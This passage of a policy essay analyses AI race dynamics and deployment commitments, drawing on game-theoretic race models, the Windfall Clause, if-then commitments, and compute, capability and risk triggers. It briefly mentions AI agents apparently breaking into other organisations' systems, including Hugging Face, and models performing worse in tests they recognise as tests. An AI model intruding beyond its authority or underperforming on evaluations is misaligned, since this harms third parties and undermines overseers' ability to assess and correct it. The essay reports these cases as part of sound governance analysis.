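Developers who cannot confer can still correct for the unilateralist's curse by raising their own standards. Each should ask what deployment would be worth if its own estimate were the most optimistic of all. In one illustration, a developer acting alone should deploy whenever its estimate is above zero. If two developers can act, each should wait for an estimate of 0.54 standard deviations, and if four can, for an estimate of 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people are wrong to think the curse afflicts every kind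 of agent. But a developer can correct this way only if it knows roughly how many others could deploy and how good their tests are, and companies that use their best systems only internally hide both.

A more awkward objection to deferring to others comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that more conformity would have made the past better. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would have kept them secret if he had deferred to colleagues with the same security clearance. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. One reply is that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who did harm. Another is that past societies may have been so deferential that some excess of lone action did them good. Neither reply settles how much lone action there should be today, but the objection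 is weakest for irreversible steps.

### The race model

Real developers also want to beat their competitors. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, and that competition gives otherwise responsible developers a reason to cut corners.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a competition in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability, c, between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

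Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and if e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the result depends on skill and the less a team gains by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. Suppose there are n teams and none knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

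s = μ/(en),

with complete safety as the limit if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore reduce safety. With μ and e both at 1, two teams each choose a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, which makes it 80 per cent. If the enmity between two teams halves, both choose complete safety.

The teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. If everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can win only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's safety, s. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e measures how much worse it considers a win by the leader than its own. The second team stops trying to win once s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses exactly that level of safety, which falls as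 its lead narrows.

There is also a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability and the weaker ones take more risks. With μ at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
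| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is always least likely when teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, but whether it is safer for capabilities to be public or for each team to know only its own can vary. With two teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent when capabilities are public and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own. More teams can reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks.

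A later model of races between states, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also finds that information about rivals can lead states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, or harder if they learn they are close.

### When rivals can respond to each other

In the race model, each team chooses its level of safety once. Companies can watch each other for years and change course, and when they can, some kinds of information help.

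In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that improve their technology until they decide to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and pushing the frontier further risks a disaster that ends the profits of both. Even if its rival stood still, a firm would continue as long as the growth rate of its profits exceeded the rate of disaster. A firm whose own improvements raised its profits by 20 per cent a year would accept a disaster rate of almost 20 per cent a year. It counts only its own lost profits as the harm from a disaster, so everyone else would want it to stop much sooner.

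At higher levels of risk, each firm prefers to stop if the other does too. Two chief executives have described their own positions this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

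In the model, the firms stop at a definite point if each sees immediately when the other has stopped. If each learns this only after a delay, a firm that stops alone falls behind before its rival can respond, and both may race until there is a disaster. They may also race to disaster if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop.

In a second model, firms can also slow down, pause and restart. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and that danger arises only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α when its own technology advances at top speed and shrink at rate β when its rival's does. If both race, profits grow at α − β, and if both keep pace with safety research, they grow at g(α − β). Both therefore do better by keeping pace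 if the disaster rate from racing exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). If profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both race, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, that threshold is 5 per cent a year.

Each firm is still tempted to pull ahead, since it would gain at the full rate of α while its rival held back. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. When the risk is high, keeping pace is stable and racing is not. In between, both are stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

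A rival finds it harder to keep pace with a firm that can hide its progress until deployment, because the firm can build a larger lead before the rival reacts. This part of the model assumes that a hidden system poses no danger until its developer deploys it. That is too optimistic, since an AI system that OpenAI used only internally was the main driver of the Hugging Face break-in.

In these models, a developer may hurry if it learns that a rival is close behind, but may be able to stop if it learns that the rival has stopped. Developers might therefore do more good by reporting whether they have kept to their limits than by publishing how capable their unreleased systems are.

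An experiment offers weak evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play competing companies. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The winner received a prize but could then lose everything they had earned. The probability of this loss rose with their share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

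Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In later analyses of 338 players, which the researchers had not planned in advance, the clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. If the rival had just played unsafe, a player's odds of playing unsafe were nearly twice what they were when the two were level and had both just played safe. Players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks, but this effect was not significant in every analysis. The players risked only their own earnings, whereas a company's haste can hurt people outside the race.

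### Commercial reasons to hurry and to wait

Companies divide limited money and staff between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. Once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Racing can be rational for a firm if a rival's AGI would expose it to the same danger and leave it without the profits.

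Deploying too soon can also lose a company money, because customers may leave and people it has harmed may sue. *To regulate or not* (2019) models an AI race in which teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and a team caught being unsafe earns nothing from its products in that round. If cutting corners made a team one and a half times as fast, a chance of discovery above one in three would outweigh the gain in sales, even before counting the customers who moved to safer rivals. Where buyers or regulators can find faults quickly, a company may be careful without a special rule.

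This works less well for rare and very large harms. For example, a hypothetical company worth 100 can earn 5 by launching early, with a 1 per cent chance of doing 1,000 of damage to other people. The expected damage is 10, so the launch is bad for society overall. But the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 1 and it launches. Customers are also an unreliable check when the harm falls on someone else, as it did at Hugging Face. And a company may hope that nobody can prove which system caused the damage.

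Companies do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did with its September 2026 pause, which it said was costly. But OpenAI paused after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, so the pause is better evidence that companies respond to known failures than that they wait when the danger is uncertain.

A developer that is far enough ahead can also take precautions and still win. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to keep a lead that it could "cash in" for extra safety work. The race model partly supports him, since a leader takes full precautions once its lead, Δ, is at least as large as the enmity between teams, e. But leads that large become rarer as more teams compete. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of such a lead is 25 per cent with two teams and 3 per cent with five.

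Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes that the leader would spend its lead on safety and that China would not start a preventive war. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. A cautious leader's rivals might not wait either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competing states, finds that a weaker state will usually hold back a risky technology until it catches up, but only if it is far behind or hostility is moderate.

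### A rule that binds one developer alone

One developer is unlikely to remove the danger of the curse by itself. Suppose one of the five developers in the first example adopts a strict rule that cuts its own chance of wrongly deploying from 10 to 2 per cent. The chance that at least one of the five deploys the unsafe system falls only from 41 to 36 per cent. If all five adopt the rule, that chance falls to just under 10 per cent.

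In a race, the effect of a promise to be safe depends on how many rivals there are and whether they believe it. Armstrong and colleagues do not include such promises, but their model can be extended to cover them. Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and μ and enmity are both 1. Each would normally choose a safety of 0.5. If one team publicly binds itself to complete safety, the other can take more precautions and still have a good chance of winning, so its best choice rises to about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. The bound team now wins a third of the time instead of half, but its wins are always safe, so its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If it took the same precautions secretly, its rival would stay at 0.5, the chance of disaster would still be about 44 per cent, and the careful team's payoff would fall to 0.125.

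With five teams, a public promise by one of them reduces the risk much less. The other four keep racing one another, and each raises its safety only from 0.2 to about 0.25. The chance of disaster falls from 80 to about 75 per cent, and the team that made the promise almost never wins.

A developer can limit this sacrifice by promising to hold back only while its rivals do the same. But Fudenberg and Koh find that when it takes time to see whether a rival has stopped, each firm would like to stop second, so two such promises could leave each firm waiting for the other. A shared starting date would help. Young (2025) argues in *Who's Driving?* that developers can keep cooperating if checks are affordable and penalties credible, but only sketches the proof.

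## What is gained by deciding before the system exists?

There are four arguments for developers to agree on limits years before a system is ready to run. Once a developer has a valuable system, it will be tempted to abandon its earlier plans, and its staff will find it hard to judge the risks fairly. A developer will also have less reason to share power once it knows it is ahead. And if progress becomes very fast, there may be no time to deliberate.

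### Plans that stop being attractive

The economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that governments do not always get the best result by choosing the best action at each moment. Suppose a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. Once houses stand there, its best option is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams. It could have avoided the expense by banning construction beforehand.

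This problem is called time inconsistency. A plan that is best when its maker adopts it stops being attractive when the time comes to carry it out. The government in the flood plain example does badly, even though it is well informed and looks ahead, because people act today on what they expect it to do later.

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment, u, falls below its natural rate, u*, only when prices rise faster than people expected:

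u = λ(xᵉ − x) + u*,

where x is inflation, xᵉ is the inflation people expected and λ is a positive constant. A government that dislikes unemployment is tempted to let prices rise a little faster than people expect. But people learn to expect this, so xᵉ catches up with x. The country then has high inflation and just as many people out of work. A government with no choice but to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

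The same thing can happen in an AI race. In the earlier example of two teams, one team's public promise of complete safety led its rival to raise its own safety to about 0.82. If the first team can then change its mind, its best choice is to cut its own safety to about 0.70, which raises its payoff from 0.33 to 0.43 and the chance of disaster from 12 to 26 per cent. But a rival that expects this will not take the extra precautions, so both teams return to a safety of 0.5 and a payoff of 0.25, which is less than the 0.33 the first team would get if it couldn't change its mind.

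The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) makes the general point that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down, because others then have to adjust. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) considers another reason for binding oneself. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew that the Sirens' song would change what he wanted. Unlike the government on the flood plain, which wants the same thing throughout, he expected his own judgement to fail. An AI developer may face both problems.

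According to *Pre-Commitment*, an AI Alignment Forum entry edited by Chris Leong and others, game theorists usually treat people as committed to a promise if they would lose more than they would gain by breaking it. Suppose a company promises to wait six months before deploying a system, and would lose $2 billion in customers and staff if it broke that promise. The company waits if deploying early would earn it $500 million, but not if it would earn $20 billion. The temptation to break the promise grows with the value of the system, so a penalty that looked severe when the company made the promise may be far too small when the system is ready.

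### Judging one's own system

William Saunders, who worked for three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people who have spent a lot of time building something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about its dangers. He therefore prefers principles that would work in many situations, including when the people following them are wrong.

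Saunders began thinking about such principles when OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a system at the highest level, "Critical", which included systems that could help cause millions of deaths. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether OpenAI might ever want to deploy such a system. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release systems at the two highest levels unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company adopted it. The commitment was probably easier to win because nobody in the discussion had a Critical system to sell. Saunders remained uneasy because the chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers.

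Two of Saunders's eight principles concern any decision that might lead to disaster. The people deciding should seek the broadest and most legitimate authority they can, and should include some people without a conflict of interest. They should also not impose significant risks on others unless independent parties have reviewed overwhelming evidence of net benefit. Saunders thinks benefits of 1.1 times the costs are not enough, but ten times might be.

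In the earlier invented example, a system with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful had expected benefits of 90 and expected losses of 20. Deploying it has a positive expected value, but a tenfold standard would keep it off because the benefits are only 4.5 times the losses. The ratio reaches ten when the chance of harm falls to about 4.8 per cent, which is also where a year of waiting stopped being worthwhile.

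Four more principles are about racing, by which Saunders means doing something otherwise harmful because letting someone else win seems worse. Developers should write down in advance when they would stop racing, and keep checking how close their rivals really are. They should weigh the harm of a rival's victory against the risks of the race, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The remaining two principles are to deny power to unaccountable people and to notice when one can no longer uphold one's principles. In that case, Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave, as he left OpenAI.

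These principles are too loose to serve as a deployment rule on their own. A biased developer will also be biased about whether its evidence is "overwhelming", and the tenfold margin is only Saunders's tentative suggestion. He would probably have opposed the first nuclear test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been one in a thousand, but he doubts that anyone will understand AI well enough to estimate its risks so precisely. His principles would be more useful as a standard for outsiders to apply. He warns that if nobody develops one, society will be stuck with whatever companies write to justify decisions they already want to make.

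He also draws a lesson from the atomic bomb, that scientists who want conditions on a technology have the most bargaining power before they have built it. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd had great influence when they wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb, but almost none over its use. Szilárd and other scientists later petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him.

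### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they would hold in it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that people are behind a partial veil with advanced AI, since nobody is sure who will create it or when. Most people would prefer a modest sum for certain to a small chance of a fortune, so they would benefit from an insurance-like scheme that shared some of the gains.

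*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the United States and China have more reason to agree to share power before either reaches superintelligence. In principle, each could promise that if it got there first, it would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect each country to prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of them. Once one country has won, it has no incentive to share. Similarly, almost everyone within a country would now agree that no small group should be able to seize the government, but as it becomes clearer who might gain that power, those people will do more to keep it.

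Suppose two rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each values an amount at its square root, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. An equal share is worth √50, or about 7.07, to each. Gambling on the whole prize is worth 10 times the chance of winning. A rival therefore agrees to share only while it thinks its chance of winning is below about 71 per cent. At even odds the gamble is worth only 5, so both prefer to share.

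A rival that refuses an equal share might still accept a larger one. If its chance of winning is p, it will take any share above 100p².

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the other will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 71% | 50 | 9 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 |
| 99% | 98 | 0.01 |

A deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but the weaker side gets less as the odds approach certainty. At 90 per cent, it can get at most 19.

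The danger of racing makes sharing more attractive. If racing has a probability d of destroying the prize, and sharing removes that danger, racing is worth only 10p(1 − d). With d at 20 per cent, a rival prefers an equal split unless its chance of winning exceeds about 88 per cent. With d above about 29 per cent, even a rival certain to win would rather share.

These results depend on the assumption that the rivals value a prize by the square root of its size. If they valued it in proportion to its size, and there were no danger, both would accept an equal split only at exactly even odds. A rival that considered anything less than victory almost worthless would gamble even then. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn find it plausible that typical individuals value extra power less as they gain more of it, but heads of state and of AI companies may not be typical.

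### The common good principle and the Windfall Clause

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a very general early agreement, the common good principle, under which people would build superintelligence solely to benefit humanity as a whole, guided by moral ideals that most people share. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains why he might settle for something so vague. Early talks benefit from people not knowing who will gain, but they are hard to start because the project does not yet seem important. One member agreed that everyone would support the principle beforehand, but doubted that a party with an advantage would share that advantage, particularly with competitors or enemies.

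A company could honour the principle and still make money. Bostrom's example was a promise to share profits above a very high threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea. AI companies would commit, before any had a serious prospect of such profits, to donate a large part of them for the benefit of humanity. The amount would depend on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

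| Profits as a share of gross world product | Share owed of the profits within that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Based on 2017 world output of about $81 trillion, the 1 per cent rate would start at profits of $81 billion and the 20 per cent rate at $810 billion. The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on risks from technology, notes that even the most profitable company's profits are several hundred billion dollars short of 1 per cent of world output.

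O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy they project at $268 trillion. It would owe about $488 billion, or a tenth of its profits. For a company in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of owing that sum every year from 2060 for ever, they put the expected cost at only $649 million, using a discount rate of 10 per cent. Their inputs seem to give about $1 billion instead. Either figure is modest for a large company, since the biggest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million in cash. If the company were certain to earn the profits and about to receive them, the same duty would cost nearly $4.9 trillion.

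The low expected cost also matters legally. American company directors must act in the company's interest, and courts judge a decision by what it was worth when the directors made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. Earlier that year, the company was worth about $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from the options, which would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but they were reasonable when Facebook granted them.

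A commenter on *FHI Report*, a post about a longer version of the proposal, objects that such a clause could discourage useful investment, because a 20 per cent return would shrink to 5 per cent after a 25 per cent tax and a 50 per cent donation. Under the 2019 brackets, however, the 50 per cent rate applies only to profits above a tenth of world output.

A more serious limitation for a deployment rule is that the clause requires a winner to share money but not control. The winner could pay everything it owed and still decide alone how to use its system.

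### When the leader is already clear

A few American and Chinese companies are visibly ahead, so the veil of ignorance is thinner than it was when Bostrom proposed his principle. But the winner is still uncertain. If five companies each had a 20 per cent chance, an equal share of the prize would be worth 4.47 to each on the square-root scale, compared with 2 for the gamble. A country with almost no chance of winning, however, has almost nothing to offer the leaders in exchange for a share, so an agreement among them could easily leave it out.

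Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, test whether companies would want to leave a clause after learning who leads. They add the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which less safety means more speed. The winner donates a share τ of the prize. Companies value each donated unit at 1 − w, where w runs from 0, as good as keeping the money, to 1, as bad as disaster. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, so it has the same effect on safety as reducing enmity from e to

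e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

If the winner donates everything, the gap disappears and all the companies choose complete safety. Each can then expect a payoff of 1 − w.

A company gains by signing early if 1 − w is more than its expected payoff from racing. With two companies, μ at 2, enmity at 0.5 and capabilities public during the race, that payoff is 0.58, so the companies will sign if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five companies and enmity at 1, the payoff is only 0.07, so 7 cents is enough. As in the square-root example, a more dangerous race gives companies more reason to agree.

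Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw later. For a full pledge, their formulas support this only when the race is dangerous. A leader that would choose safety s without a clause gets s if the clause lapses and 1 − w if it remains, so it prefers to withdraw if s is greater than 1 − w. If companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents, they sign early in both races. The leader would then want to withdraw about 72 per cent of the time in the two-company race, usually because its lead is large enough for it to be safe anyway, and about 17 per cent of the time in the five-company race.

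A leader that stays may still press for a weaker clause. A leader that would choose a safety of 0.5 with no clause has a payoff of 0.5 in that case, 0.6 under a full pledge, and 0.75 if it donates only 62.5 per cent, the smallest share that still makes complete safety its best choice. Drafters should therefore expect demands to renegotiate a full pledge, and might do better to start with a moderate one.

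### Promises that cost nothing to make

The Windfall Clause is easy to sign because it probably costs very little. A company that didn't intend to pay would sign just as readily, so its signature is little evidence of its intentions. Payment comes due only after a company has won the race. In Bova and colleagues' model, the winner then raises its payoff from 1 − τw to 1 by refusing to pay. They acknowledge that it may also have become powerful enough to disrupt any legal case against it. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about loopholes and creative accounting. OpenAI's abandoned cap on investors' returns had a similar purpose to the clause.

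Some proposals partly address the problem of making these commitments credible. O'Keefe and colleagues start the payments under their windfall clause at 0.1 per cent of gross world product, partly to test the clause while the sums are small. If a company evades a payment of a few million dollars, everyone else has warning before the large payments fall due. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company risks making a sacrifice alone. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that making such commitments credible is "very challenging" and hope that AI itself will help, but that help may come too late, because people need to rely on the promise before then.

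An early promise is most useful if it quickly creates something hard to undo, such as a law or a contract with outsiders who can sue. Its value does not depend on proving that anyone has good intentions.

### Too little time to deliberate

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of technological progress to take less than a decade once AI can replace human researchers. They estimate that the total intellectual work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Once AI does about as much of this work as humans do, research overall would accelerate sharply.

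If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb three months after starting the Manhattan Project. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

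People and institutions would not speed up to match. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn note that countries typically take years or decades to develop and implement well-considered international norms. In the Covid pandemic, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this may have been partly because such meetings had to be announced 15 days ahead. That requirement was itself a rule written in advance, so drafters who worry about speed also need to include a quick procedure for emergencies.

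The forecast extrapolates from recent trends, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress could slow. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the effects of AI will take decades, there will be time to deliberate. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation has little downside if the acceleration never comes. That is true of research, training and draft agreements, but less true of a binding ban, which could hold back useful systems for years.

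Even so, some work is worth finishing early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on an event that would mark the start of the acceleration, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed event, a series of modest advances might never convince people that anything serious was happening. They also urge researchers to organise soon and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. Like Szilárd and Einstein, the researchers would lose most of their influence once others no longer needed them.

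### Leaving the choice to people who know more

An early rule may be wrong, and later decision-makers will know much more about AI than anyone does today. They may also have superintelligent advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that, for this reason, some problems should wait. For example, searching by hand for drugs has limited value if AI may soon find them much faster.

People can wait for better advice only if they will still be free to act on it. A group might use moderately capable AI to seize a government or a company before superintelligence exists. It would then control the superintelligence, and nobody else could ask the system to restore the balance of power. People can also lose the chance to decide later because the first agreement tends to last. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the main treaty on outer space has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

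The people who write early rules are not neutral either. Elster came to doubt his comparison of constitution makers to Ulysses, and argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that constitutions often bind other people rather than those who write them. A few leading developers might likewise write rules that protect their lead and present them as self-restraint.

An early rule can reduce this danger by postponing a decision instead of making it. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people have time to decide with better advice how to govern space. A deployment rule could similarly forbid giving an AI system command of an army until a legislature had voted on it, and leave the terms to the legislature.

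## What if the rule is written too early and proves wrong?

A rule adopted early may guard against the wrong danger. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge recalled a British royal commission that studied the motor car in the early twentieth century and thought its most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. A strict law on dust would have done nothing about crashes, exhaust fumes or cities built around traffic. By the time people understood those problems, they depended on cars, and change had become slow and expensive.

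The Collingridge dilemma is that people can steer a technology most easily while it is new, when they know least about its effects. By the time they know what needs to change, businesses and habits that depend on the technology make it hard to change. Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to look actively for signs of error.

Waiting for better information does not guarantee a better rule. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI down eventually, and argues that policymakers will then adopt a flawed mechanism unless people work out the mechanisms now.

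### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, distinguishes laws by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires when applying it. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving faster than is reasonable is a standard. Many commitments by AI developers are partly standards in Kaplow's sense. If a company promises not to deploy a model without "sufficient" safeguards, someone still has to decide later what is sufficient.

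Rules take more work to write than standards, because lawmakers must decide in advance how to handle situations that may never arise. Standards leave those decisions to officials, which makes them harder to apply, since officials must work out each case and people who want to obey have to guess what the officials will decide. Rules therefore tend to be the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

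Suppose it takes 1,000 days of expert work to design an exact test for dangerous models and 10 days to apply it to each one. A looser standard takes 100 days to write, but 110 days to apply to each model. The exact test takes less work overall once officials have judged more than nine models. If they judge 20 models a year, the test takes 1,200 days in the first year and the standard takes 2,300. But if AI changes so quickly that experts must redesign the test every six months, the test takes 2,200 days a year, about as much as the standard.

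A standard also leaves the judgement until the system is finished, when its developer is most biased. This matters much less if an outsider applies the standard.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) proposes deciding as much as possible early without assuming that a danger will appear. If a model turns out to have a named capability before the matching safeguards are ready, its developer must delay deployment or even development. In one example, if a model could walk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that customers can't easily get that help from it. The developer must also test for the capability often enough to find it before customers do.

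People who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still sign such a commitment. Someone who doubts that models will ever have the capability it names expects to pay for little more than the tests. Karnofsky thought early commitments would be rough, and hoped companies would improve them through practice before governments drew on them for regulation.

The "if" in an if-then commitment may still name a capability that turns out not to matter, and the "then" may name safeguards that no longer work when they are needed. The "if" also has to be something people can observe, and each option has its own weaknesses.

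### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Levy and Perl (2026) note in *Bounding the Black Box* that the European Union's AI Act applies extra requirements to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, and an inspector can roughly check it against the developer's chips and electricity use.

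But the figure measures training compute, and developers can make a model more capable in other ways. They can let it reason for longer before it answers, which uses compute after training. They can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, which gives the small model much of the large one's ability with much less training compute.

Compute thresholds become outdated quickly because training methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained just under a threshold four years after lawmakers set it would perform as well as one trained with 64 times as much compute when the rule was written.

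Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead limit the share of its compute a company uses to make models more capable, and have independent auditors check the company's accounts. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research on AI) by a year. They consider that too little on its own.

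A cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research also weakens over time, because companies keep buying chips. A company that cut its share from 64 to 15 per cent while acquiring ten times as many chips would still have more than twice as much compute for this research as before. Companies could also relabel their research to avoid the cap. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary of capabilities research is fuzzy, and would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI.

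### Measured capability

A capability trigger depends on what a model does in tests, which indicates danger more directly than the compute used to train it. Developers can evade the trigger by putting little effort into testing, since a model often does much better with good tools and instructions. A model may also perform worse in a test than in use, particularly if it can tell that it is being tested. Tests cover only the abilities that somebody thought to look for.

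The evaluation group METR publishes one of the best-known measures, the time horizon. This is the length of task, based on timing skilled people, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, its estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

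The invented company's rule starts when a model can do a week of an engineer's work. If a week means 40 hours, someone drafting the rule in August 2025, when models could handle tasks of 214 minutes, might have thought the trigger was far off. It was about three and a half doublings away, so with a doubling every four months, models would have reached it around October 2026, several months after the test stopped being reliable at that length.

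METR can add longer tasks, but it has to time people doing them, which is slow and expensive when a task takes a week. Its estimates also change when its method does. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which cut recent estimates by up to 20 per cent, so an AI system just above a threshold in February could have been below it in April. A rule that relies on such a test should specify which version counts and who may replace that version.

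### Estimated risk

A risk trigger applies when the estimated chance of some harm exceeds a set level. For example, a rule might forbid the use of any system with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a thousand people. The limit goes out of date much more slowly than the estimate, because AI systems' abilities change much faster than people's tolerance for deaths. Someone has to redo the estimate for each new model and each new use.

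Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to work from, so a risk estimate depends heavily on judgement and is easy to lower. If the estimate is the product of five uncertain probabilities, an assessor who lowers each by a third cuts the result by 87 per cent without making any single number look absurd.

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies use tolerable levels of risk to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Published risk reports may reveal some errors. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds the reports from leading companies enlightening, but doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a determined company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with California's SB 53 in addition to its own safety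 policy.

### Testing against a fixed failure rate

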